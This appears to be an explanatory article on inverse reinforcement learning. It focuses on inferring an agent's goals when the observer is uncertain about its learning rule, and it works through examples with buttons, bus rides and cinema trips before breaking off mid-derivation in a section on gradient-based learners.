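# Inferring goals under uncertainty about how an agent learns

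## Goals, behaviour and learning rules

Inferring a goal from behaviour means working out what an agent, such as a person, an animal or an AI system, wants by watching what it does. In machine learning, this problem is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores how good each action or outcome is for the agent, and searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total reward. IRL starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. For example, an observer with records of a cyclist's trips could estimate how many extra minutes the cyclist will ride to avoid a hill.

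To infer an agent's goal from its actions, an observer must also assume something about how goals produce actions. Skalse and Abate (2023) call this assumption the behavioural model in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*. Most IRL methods assume that the agent already knows its surroundings and acts well in them, apart from some noise. But a cyclist who moved to town last week may ride over the hill because she has not found the way round it. If the agent is still learning, the behavioural model must include a learning rule, the procedure by which experience changes the agent's estimates or choices. Assuming the wrong learning rule can lead the observer to infer the wrong goal. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that recommends films to someone who is still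 discovering their taste and samples several genres before settling on thrillers. If the system treated every early choice as a settled preference, it would keep recommending films from genres the viewer had only been trying out.

### Origins in machine learning and economics

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In the version restated in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), the observer has a model of the agent's surroundings and a record of what the agent did and could sense in varied circumstances, and must find the reward function that the agent is optimising. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) reports two of Russell's motives. The first is that human and animal behaviour is hard to model by hand,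 so a method that extracts the model from data would help. The second is that a reward function transfers to new surroundings better than a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, if a bridge closure makes a memorised delivery route unusable, a courier can still use a preference for short journeys to choose a new route.

Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), their introduction used bee foraging and birdsong as motivating cases. Ng and Russell described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then gave three methods for choosing one of them. Two of the methods need the whole policy, and the third works from a finite sample of observed behaviour. They regarded the reward function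 as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes in an introduction to the field. They also recognised the main difficulty, which is that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any data. Other reward functions that no data can tell apart are harder to dismiss.

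Economists had developed much the same approach earlier. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces their work to McFadden's 1973 study of single choices and Rust's 1987 extension to sequences of choices. Economists wanted to predict what people would do under policies that nobody had tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. A 2022 study therefore inferred car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate the alternatives. In machine learning, Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project as the largest published application of IRL. It fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. This improvement is good evidence that the inferred rewards are useful for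 recommending routes. It is harder to establish whether they are the travellers' actual goals, but the recommendations do not depend on that.

### Choices, values and regret

The simplest setting for the theory is the bandit, named after the slot machine. An agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions, each of which gives a random reward whose average the agent does not know. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses two machines that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.8, and nothing otherwise. One policy for this bandit is to play the second machine nine times in ten.

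Regret measures the cost of not knowing which machine is better. It is the reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best action:

Regret after T plays = T × (average reward of the best action) − (sum of the average rewards of the actions taken)

Each play of the worse machine adds 0.6 to the regret on average, so a hundred such plays add 60. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per play tends to zero, even though the total may keep growing. For example, a learner with a total regret of 6 after 100 plays and 12 after 10,000 has reduced its average regret per play from 0.06 to 0.0012.

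Most choices change the situation in which the next one is made. Researchers model such choices with a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. For a driver, the state could be the current junction, the action a turn, and the reward the negative of the number of minutes the next stretch takes. A bandit is an MDP with a single state, like a slot machine that stays the same whatever the player does.

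In an MDP, an action can bring a negative reward now but lead to larger rewards later. The action value, written Q(s, a), accounts for both because it is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and following its policy afterwards. If an action brings a reward of −1 now and 10 at the next step, with γ = 0.9 and no rewards after that, its value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

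An agent that always took the action with the highest value would be perfectly predictable, and real agents are not. The usual remedy is Boltzmann-rational choice, also known as softmax, in which better actions are likelier but not certain:

Probability of action a in state s = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(β × Q(s, b))

The parameter β sets how closely choices follow values. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the agent chooses the better one with probability 0.5 at β = 0, 0.881 at β = 2 and 0.99995 at β = 10.

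Researchers disagree about what the randomness represents. Wilson and Collins treat it as mistakes or exploration. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust derive, the agent makes no mistakes. Each action carries a small extra payoff that the agent can see and the observer cannot, such as a passing craving for something sour, and the agent picks the action with the highest total payoff. If the hidden payoffs follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the observed choice frequencies match the Boltzmann formula exactly. Much of the IRL literature reaches the same formula by adding a bonus for randomness to the agent's reward. None of these three accounts includes learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that Boltzmann rationality describes imperfect optimisation, not learning, so they add a separate assumption that the learner's estimates approach the true rewards over time.

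### Running the model backwards

A behavioural model goes from a reward function R to a prediction about actions. Bayes' rule reverses it. The observer gives each candidate reward function a prior probability, multiplies that by the probability of the observed actions if the candidate were true, and rescales so that the results sum to 1:

P(R given the actions) = P(the actions given R) × P(R) / sum over all candidates R′ of P(the actions given R′) × P(R′)

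Ramachandran and Amir brought this scheme to IRL. They wanted a probability distribution over reward functions because more than one reward function usually fits the behaviour. In their example, an agent repeatedly takes an action that leads at random to one of three states, and a high reward at any of the three would explain the agent's choice. They calculated the probability of each action with the Boltzmann formula, using the values an optimal agent would assign, and multiplied these probabilities across the whole record.

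That multiplication depends on Ramachandran and Amir's stated assumption that the agent's policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change with anything the agent has done or seen. They also exclude exploration, in which an agent gives up reward to gain information. The agent may have learned its policy earlier, but it must have stopped learning before the observer arrived.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, list ordinary cases in which people are still learning. A person showing a robot how to do a task gets quicker with practice. A listener cannot know how much they enjoy a genre of music before hearing some of it. Someone labelling images may misread the instructions at first and understand them only after more examples.

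### A learner in two parts

To handle such cases, Giles and Chan split a learner into two functions, F and L. F takes the learner's current internal estimates and returns a policy. L takes those estimates and the latest experience and returns new estimates. In their simulations, F is the Boltzmann formula applied to estimated values. One simple choice of L keeps a running average of the rewards that followed each action, starting from an estimate of 0. The first reward replaces the 0, the second counts for half of the new average, and the third counts for a third.

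Psychologists divide the work in the same way. Wilson and Collins pair a softmax choice rule with the Rescorla–Wagner learning rule, under which

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

where the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 0 rises to 0.1 after one reward of 1 and to 0.19 after another. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for MDPs, has the same form, except that the reward in the bracket gains a second term: the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Other rules have no estimates of value in them. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats an action that paid and abandons one that did not, with occasional random choices, while a "choice kernel" tracks only how often the person chose each option lately and so describes habit. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners in Restless Bandit Problems*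 applies the split to people and artificial networks alike, with 21 candidate models that each join a learning rule to a choice rule.

Separating the two parts also shows that actions depend most directly on the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, imagine watching a friend play a row of slot machines without seeing the payouts. The friend chooses machines based on beliefs about them, so three unlucky pulls on the best machine could lead the friend to avoid it for a while. An observer who assumed the friend was an expert would then conclude that the machine was poor.

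Inferring a learner's goals takes one more step than inferring an expert's. In Giles and Chan's procedure, the observer keeps a separate simulated learner for every candidate reward function, all with the same starting estimates. Each simulated learner's policy assigns a probability to the next stretch of observed behaviour, and the observer uses these probabilities to update the candidates by Bayes' rule. The observer then works out the rewards that the behaviour would have earned under each candidate, without using the true rewards, and applies L to update each simulated learner's estimates before the next stretch. The observer must supply F, L and the starting estimates. An error in any of them is a form of misspecification, a difference between the behavioural model the observer assumes and the one that produced the data.

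### Two buttons and two fruits

A small example, adapted from one of Giles and Chan's, shows how much an inference about goals depends on L. In each round, a person faces two new, unmarked buttons, one of which gives an apple and the other a banana, and presses twice. The observer sees the first press give an apple, then sees the person press the other button, and has to infer which fruit the person prefers.

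The observer considers two reward functions and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. The liked fruit is worth +1 and the other −1. The person values an unseen button at 0 and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 2. At the first press both buttons have value 0, so the person is equally likely to get an apple or a banana whichever fruit they like, and only the switch gives the observer evidence about their preference.

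Suppose the person repeats what paid off, so that the reward from a press becomes the estimate for that button. If they prefer bananas, the apple takes its button down to −1 while the other stays at 0, and the probability of switching is

exp(2 × 0) / (exp(2 × 0) + exp(2 × −1)) = 1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.881

If they prefer apples, the button goes up to +1 and the probability of switching is 1 / (1 + 7.389) = 0.119. Bayes' rule then gives bananas a probability of

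(0.5 × 0.881) / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119) = 0.881

Under another possible learning rule, the person tires of what they have just enjoyed. In its simplest form, this rule reverses the sign of the update, so a liked fruit lowers the estimate for its button to −1 and a disliked one raises it to +1. An apple-lover now switches with probability 0.881 and a banana-lover with probability 0.119. After the same two presses, the probability that the person prefers apples is 0.881. The second half of the rule is odd as psychology, since few people come to like a button because it gave them something they dislike. If a disliked fruit instead left the estimate at 0, a banana-lover would switch half the time, and the probability of apples would be 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.5) = 0.638, which still favours apples but less strongly.

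A person who tries everything once is certain to switch, whichever fruit they like, so the observer's probability stays at the prior of 0.5. It also stays at 0.5 if the person knew the buttons beforehand and chose noisily. They would press the button for their preferred fruit with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(−2)) = 0.982 and the other with probability 0.018, so one press of each has probability 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.018 for both apple-lovers and banana-lovers.

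| Assumed rule | Probability of both presses if they prefer bananas | Probability of both presses if they prefer apples | Resulting probability that they prefer bananas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what paid off | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.881 |
| Tires of what they just enjoyed | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.119 |
| Tries everything once | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Already knew the buttons, chose noisily | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.500 |

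Every row uses the same data, prior and two candidate goals. An agent that repeats what paid off and one that tires of it also share the same choice rule and β. They differ only in one sign in the update, and changing that sign takes the observer from fairly confident that the goal is bananas to equally confident that it is apples. An observer who doesn't know which learning rule is right could also spread belief over several rules, but would then have to decide how probable each one is.

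### Behaviour, judgements and internals

Button presses are evidence from behaviour, which IRL usually uses. The observer could also ask the person which fruit is better. Developers of language models collect such judgements on a large scale. People compare or rate a model's outputs, and the developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. They then use the reward model to score new outputs and train the language model further towards higher scores. An observer who asks still needs a behavioural model, because answering is also behaviour. For example, Giles and Chan's labeller who misread the instructions gives answers that change with practice.

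An observer of a trained AI system can also examine the weights that training has set and the activations the network computes as it runs. For the person at the buttons, this would be like reading their estimates directly. Even then, the observer might not be able to tell what the person wants. After the apple, a banana-lover who repeats what they enjoyed and an apple-lover who tires of what they enjoyed both hold an estimate of −1 for the first button and 0 for the second. To tell them apart, the observer would have to find the reward signal that produced the −1.

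## Why behaviour alone does not separate a goal from a learning rule

At the two unmarked buttons, a banana-lover who repeats rewarding choices and an apple-lover who tires of them choose each button with the same probabilities, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching for longer. A goal is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would be enough to determine it. Behaviour alone does not identify a goal, for two reasons. First, several reward functions can produce the same behaviour, even when the observer has the right behavioural model. Second, when the observer does not know the behavioural model, a change in the assumed model can cancel out the effect of a change in the goal. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse both problems in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and doubt that anyone can eliminate either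 one outside very narrow domains.

### A film or a bus ride

If an agent moves from A to B, it may like B or dislike A, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Potential shaping is a general recipe for producing such alternatives. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for states where the episode ends, and define a new reward function:

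R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel from one step to the next along any path. The first step adds γΦ(s′), where s′ is the state the agent reaches, and the second step subtracts Φ(s′), which the discount factor γ reduces to γΦ(s′). Only −Φ(s) remains, where s is the starting state, and the agent's actions cannot change it. Every action value in s therefore falls by Φ(s), and the differences between actions stay the same.

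Suppose a person at home can stay in or take a bus to the cinema and watch a film. The three states are home, the cinema and the end of the evening. Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 at the cinema and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Reward under R | Added by shaping | Reward under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus from home to the cinema | −1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 8 |
| Film, then the evening ends | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
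| Staying in, then the evening ends | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Under R, the person dislikes the bus but takes it to see the film, whereas under R′ they enjoy the bus and do not care about the film. Taking the bus is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 under R and 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 8 under R′, while staying in is worth 7 under both. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 therefore takes the bus with probability 0.881 in either case.

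Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identified every change to the reward that leaves a Boltzmann-rational policy the same in a known environment. Besides potential shaping, the only such change is what they call S′-redistribution. The observer can move reward between the possible results of an action as long as the average stays the same. If the bus is late half the time, a reward of −2 for a late bus and 0 for a punctual one fits the same behaviour as −1 for both. The observer can also give any reward to a step that never happens. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for a broader class of problems, including some with continuous states and actions.

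### When the environment changes

This ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. Every reward function that fits the behaviour has the same best policy in the same environment, so an assistant could plan the person's evenings as well with R′ as with R. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy either.

The difference matters once the environment changes. Suppose that under a new timetable the bus no longer stops at the cinema, and a ride uses up the evening. If the reward for taking the bus is still −1, the person almost certainly stays in. If it is 8, the person takes the bus with probability 0.881. Rawat and Rust warn of this kind of failure, in which an observer who attaches shaped rewards to states and actions can predict the wrong behaviour under new transitions.

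Skalse and colleagues, however, note that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. The two statements are compatible because the shaping formula includes the destination s′. In the example, the 8 points for the bus ride are 9 for arriving at the cinema minus 1 for the ride itself, so the 9 points disappear when the bus stops going there. But an observer who has only seen the old route cannot tell that those points depend on the destination. Skalse and colleagues proved that if rewards can depend on the destination, the observer can assign any average reward to the actions whose results have changed and still fit the old behaviour.

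One remedy is to assume part of the reward function. Economists often fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state and work out the other rewards from it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) compares this approach with the one machine learning researchers use. Rawat and Rust stress that a wrong anchor can give wrong rewards that still fit the behaviour perfectly. As an extreme case, they set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. If the agent also gets a bonus for acting randomly, as is common in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), this reward function reproduces any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, whatever the agent's actual goal is.

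The other remedy is to watch the agent in a different environment. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transitions identify the reward function up to a constant. In the bus example, one evening under the new timetable is nearly enough, because someone with the rewards in R would take the bus about once in nine million evenings. Some environments are more useful than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a pair of environments in which a reward function learned in the first works in both, while one learned in the second can fail in the first. Since expert demonstrations are expensive, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers algorithms for choosing where to request the next one, with guarantees on how many the observer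 needs.

All of this assumes that the person knows about the new timetable. Someone who has not heard of it will board the bus as usual, and an observer who overlooks this lack of knowledge will conclude that they enjoy bus rides.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without knowing how rational the person is. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows the whole policy and the environment, so any ambiguity that remains is not due to a shortage of data. A pair fits if p(R) equals the observed policy.

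Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because one possible planner ignores the rewards and always returns the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. If (p, R) fits, then (−p, −R) fits too, since the two minus signs cancel. For someone who always takes the bus to the cinema, the possible explanations include these:

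| Planner | Reward function | Why the person takes the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best plan | Bus −1, film 10, staying in 7 | The trip is worth 8 and staying in is worth 7 |
| Ignores rewards and follows a fixed policy | 0 for everything | The policy says to take the bus |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The bus gives 1 |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The bus gives −1 |
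| Chooses the worst plan | Bus 1, film −10, staying in −7 | The trip is worth −8 and staying in is worth −7 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three rows degenerate pairs, and these can fit any policy. The last row describes a fully anti-rational person who hates films and reliably does what they like least. An assistant that accepted this explanation would try to keep the person away from the cinema. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that for any policy an assistant might follow, some reward function gives that policy at least half the greatest possible regret, and the person's behaviour cannot rule out that reward function.

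### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A program that contains a fitting pair can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest fitting pair. A degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is always nearly as simple as the simplest fitting pair.

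They argue that the intended pair is probably more complex, because it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair would have to separate taste from bias in each price. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when researchers give them the opposing argument.

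This step is the weaker part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour of a complex creature. In that case, a degenerate pair would be slightly longer than the intended one. The same reasoning would count against using simplicity to separate the laws of physics from the initial state of the universe, since a "law" that lists every event would fit too.

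The argument about the anti-rational pair does not depend on this conjecture. Two minus signs turn (p, R) into (−p, −R), and two more turn it back, so neither pair can be much simpler than the other. Any small difference depends on the programming language. According to an appendix to the paper, counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

### Reversing a learning rule

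The argument also applies to agents that learn. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the state can include the agent's whole history. A learner then has a fixed policy too, which specifies what it will do after each possible history, and all the pairs in the table have counterparts for learners.

The anti-rational counterpart is easy to construct. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the learner moves its estimate towards the reward. A reversed learner moves its estimate towards the negative of the reward:

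new estimate = old estimate + α × (−reward − old estimate)

With a learning rate α of 0.1, an ordinary learner's estimate rises from 0 to 0.19 after two bananas worth 1 each. A reversed learner's estimate also rises from 0 to 0.19 after two bananas worth −1 each, because this learner flips the sign of each reward before updating. If every outcome has opposite rewards for the two learners, and they start with the same estimates and use the same choice rule, they will have the same choice probabilities after any history. The same construction works for any learning rule that takes rewards as an input.

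An observer who knows the direction of the update can learn a lot from a single switch between the two buttons. But an observer who thinks the ordinary and reversed rules are equally likely would assign bananas a probability of 0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119 = 0.5 after the same switch, and that probability stays at 0.5 however many presses follow.

Hardly anyone learns to seek out everything they dislike, so an observer of people can reasonably give the fully reversed rule a low probability. That judgement comes from prior knowledge of people rather than from the button presses. Partial reversals, however, such as tiring of a favourite fruit after eating it, are common.

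### Good predictions from a wrong model

An observer can also go wrong by making much more ordinary assumptions. In an essay on misspecification in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans discuss mistakes about what an agent can do, what it knows and what it is planning. In each case, a model can predict the observed actions well and still give the wrong values.

An observer can make a mistake when deciding what counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values. An observer who uses software to label actions in a video accepts an answer to that question without examining it. An observer who wrongly thinks an agent could have done something may also infer that the agent strongly prefers not to do it.

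Of the mistakes an observer can make, misjudging what an agent knows is the closest to the problem of learning. For example, someone might walk to a café and find it closed. An observer who assumes they knew the opening hours would infer that they wanted a walk. An observer who allows for learning could instead infer that they wanted a drink, didn't know the hours, and will check them next time.

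Steinhardt and Evans simulate inferences about a procrastinator to show how a mistaken assumption about planning affects the result. The person has nine days to do a tedious task with a utility of −1, and waits until the last day. A rational agent would do the task immediately or not at all, because the reward for finishing falls slightly each day. After six days of waiting, a model that assumes noisy rationality assigns a probability close to 1 that the person values finishing less than they dislike the work. When they finish on the last day, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because noise now accounts for the whole record under this model. A second model assumes that people may give extra weight to immediate effort and rewards (hyperbolic discounting), and it never assigns a high probability that the person doesn't care about finishing.

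Longer plans make the problem worse. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but small errors elsewhere could easily bring it below 99%. The first model's mistake becomes obvious if a shortcut to the goal appears, because it predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task instead of taking the shortcut.

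Steinhardt and Evans think the right model might not predict behaviour best in finer detail. They consider it reasonable, but not certain, to expect that it would, on the grounds that the way people study or work usually shows what they are aiming for. They point out that simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models based on grammatical structure, even though linguists had good reasons to expect the opposite.

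Better prediction would not solve every case. In their last example, Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across many imagined situations, but he may instead be addicted and in denial about the harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a slightly wrong model of an agent can lead to a large error in the inferred goal.

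### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that observations alone cannot justify. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

A single assumption of this kind can break the symmetry between the ordinary and reversed learning rules. Suppose one of the buttons sometimes gives an electric shock, and the observer assumes that a shock is worth −1 to anyone. With β = 2, someone who repeats what paid off switches buttons after a first shock with probability 0.881, and a reversed learner does so with probability 0.119. If the person switches, the probability of the ordinary rule rises from 0.5 to 0.881. When the person later switches after getting an apple from a new pair of buttons, the probability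 that they prefer bananas is

0.881 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.119 = 0.790

compared with 0.5 without the shock. More shocks would bring it close to 0.881. The calculation also assumes that people learn about fruit in the same way as they learn about shocks, which is doubtful if they tire of fruit.

Economists use the same strategy in reverse to find out what people believe. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers assumed that servers only wanted to win the game. They could then infer what the servers believed about their chances with different serves. In Bob's case, Steinhardt and Evans mention the proposal that people's choices are a better guide to their values when made after long reflection, expert advice or a trial period. An observer of a learner could assume that it improves by its own standards. This assumption rules out the reversed learner, which gets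 steadily better at obtaining what it dislikes.

Weaker restrictions, such as banning the three degenerate pairs by name or requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, are less effective. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these would still allow a pair that follows a fixed policy in half of all situations and takes the highest immediate reward in the other half. Researchers have also tried to estimate people's biases and rewards together from data, but this too requires some assumption to separate the two.

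### More environments and other evidence

Watching the agent in several environments resolves the ambiguity from potential shaping if the observer has the right behavioural model, but it does not separate a planner and reward function from their negatives. When the bus stops going to the cinema, the film-lover who chooses the best plan and the film-hater who chooses the worst plan both stay in. The film-hater does so because the bus is now worth 1 to them and staying in is worth −7. The two also agree in every other environment. New environments can rule out a particular degenerate pair, such as one that always takes the bus, but the observer can then build another to fit the new behaviour.

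Asking people to compare options also helps with potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues proved that if people compare short stretches of experience with Boltzmann noise of a known size, unlimited comparisons identify the reward for every step that can happen. An observer could ask about the bus ride without whatever comes after it. With β = 2, a person with the rewards in R would choose the ride over nothing with probability 0.119, and a person with the rewards in R′ would almost always choose it. But someone with the opposite preferences who tended to name the worse option would give the same answers, so to interpret the comparisons, the observer has to assume that people tend to name what they prefer.

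Looking inside the agent is more promising, because two agents can behave identically and still work differently. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob is betting confidently, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let him win. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and infer from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. Calling is consistent with both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this situation.

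If Alice were a computer program, the observer could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Reading the code would separate her goal from her learning rule only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. In a brain or a trained network, nobody has labelled the variables, so the observer has to work out what each one represents.

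Two learners can also behave the same way while storing opposite estimates. One might store 0.19 for a button and prefer high numbers, while the other stores −0.19 and prefers low ones. An observer who can read the numbers and follow how they affect choices can tell the two mechanisms apart. To conclude that both learners like what the button gives, the observer must also assume that an agent likes the outcomes its learning makes it seek.

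## Recovering a goal from updates when the learning rule is known

An observer who knows an agent's learning rule can work backwards from a change in the agent's behaviour to the reward that caused it. Giles and Chan's Bayesian method does this indirectly, by running the rule forwards for every candidate reward function and comparing the results with the data. Other methods solve for the reward directly. These direct methods assume different learning rules, so they require different measurements and can fail in different ways.

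### Soft policy improvement

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with a story. Alice learns a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather while Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watches. If Bob assumes that Alice is improving, he can use the changes in her play to work out what counts as winning, and he may come to play better than both Alice and her grandfather. Unlike an expert, who would show him only good moves, Alice also makes mistakes and then stops making them.

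The rule that Jacq and colleagues assume is soft policy improvement. The learner first works out the value of each action, on the assumption that it will follow its current policy afterwards. These values include a small bonus for acting randomly. It then applies the Boltzmann formula to the values to get its next policy. The observer sees both policies but not the values. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q_old(s, a) is the action's value under the old policy, taking logarithms of the formula gives

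(1/β) × ln π_new(a|s) = Q_old(s, a) − a number that is the same for every action in s

The log-probabilities therefore reveal the action values, apart from one unknown number for each state. To get from values to rewards, the observer has to remove whatever the learner expected to gain after the action. That depends on the old policy, so the formula includes a measure of how far the policy changed in the next state:

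R̄(s, a) = (1/β) × [ln π_new(a|s) + γ × average over next states s′ of D(s′)]

D(s′) = sum over all actions b of π_old(b|s′) × ln(π_old(b|s′) / π_new(b|s′))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the policy did not change. Jacq and colleagues proved that R̄ differs from the true reward function only by potential shaping.

In the cinema example, the bus is again worth −1, the film 10 and staying in 7, with γ = 0.9 and β = 2. Suppose that at the cinema the person can instead go to a café next door, which is worth 8. At first they choose at random everywhere, so being at the cinema is worth 9 on average plus 0.347 for randomness, and taking the bus is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9.347 = 7.412. After one soft improvement, they take the bus with probability 0.695 and, once at the cinema, choose the film with probability 0.982. At the cinema, D is 1.325.

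| Action | (1/β) × ln π_new | Correction for the next state | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in | −0.594 | 0 | −0.594 |
| Bus | −0.182 | 0.9 × 1.325 / 2 = 0.596 | 0.414 |
| Film | −0.009 | 0 | −0.009 |
| Café | −2.009 | 0 | −2.009 |

The recovered rewards are very different from the true ones, but they rank the plans correctly. Taking the bus and watching the film is worth 0.414 + 0.9 × (−0.009) = 0.406, which is 1.000 more than staying in and matches the true difference of 1. An observer who mistook the new policy for an expert's would infer a difference of only 0.412, because the person still values the trip as if they might end up in the café. An observer who uses the inversion corrects for this and can plan a better evening than the person does.

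Like other shaped rewards, these could mislead the observer if the bus stopped going to the cinema. If the true reward depends only on the state and the result of each action is certain, Jacq and colleagues can remove the shaping, and the observer recovers the reward up to a constant.

The exact inversion needs only two consecutive policies, but the observer must also know γ, β and the transition probabilities. In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues gave the observer a random policy that scored −19.7 and its soft improvement, which scored 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the maximum.

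In practice, an observer sees actions instead of policies, so Jacq and colleagues estimate each policy from a sample of behaviour. They then look for one reward function that explains all the updates, with a separate shaping term for each update. They tested this version with 1,000 state–action pairs per policy and deliberately set β to about 1.4 instead of its true value of about 3.3. When the learner used soft policy improvement, the observer's agent scored 4.68 against the learner's 4.18. With a Q-learner, it scored 3.65 against 3.99, a difference well within the variation between runs. Its largest lead (3.95 against 1.76) came when the "learner" had no learning rule and its policies were random mixtures of aimless and optimal behaviour.

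Jacq and colleagues also tested the method on four simulated robots that learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that does not follow the learning rule the method assumes. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, agents trained on the recovered rewards scored between 1.40 and 1.54 for three of the robots, but −0.99 for the fourth, a hopping robot. That robot often fell over early in training and stayed down, and the researchers suspect that the observer inferred a reward for lying on the ground.

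These scores show that the recovered rewards are useful for training in the same environment, even when the assumed learning rule is somewhat wrong. The scores are weaker evidence that the recovered rewards match the learner's own.

### Following the gradient

Soft policy improvement requires every policy to be better than the last. People have setbacks, and so do many algorithms. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, replace this requirement with a different rule. Their learner has a policy with adjustable parameters θ, such as a score for each route that a cyclist might take. After each round of experience, it changes the parameters in the direction that raises its expected total reward J fastest:

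θ_new = θ_old + α × ∇J(θ_old)

The gradient ∇J gives the rate at which J changes with each parameter, and α is the learning rate. The inversion works even if a step is so long that it makes the policy worse.

Ramponi and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already knows, such as minutes and metres of climbing. If ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the expected totals of two features under the current policy, then J = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂, and the update becomes

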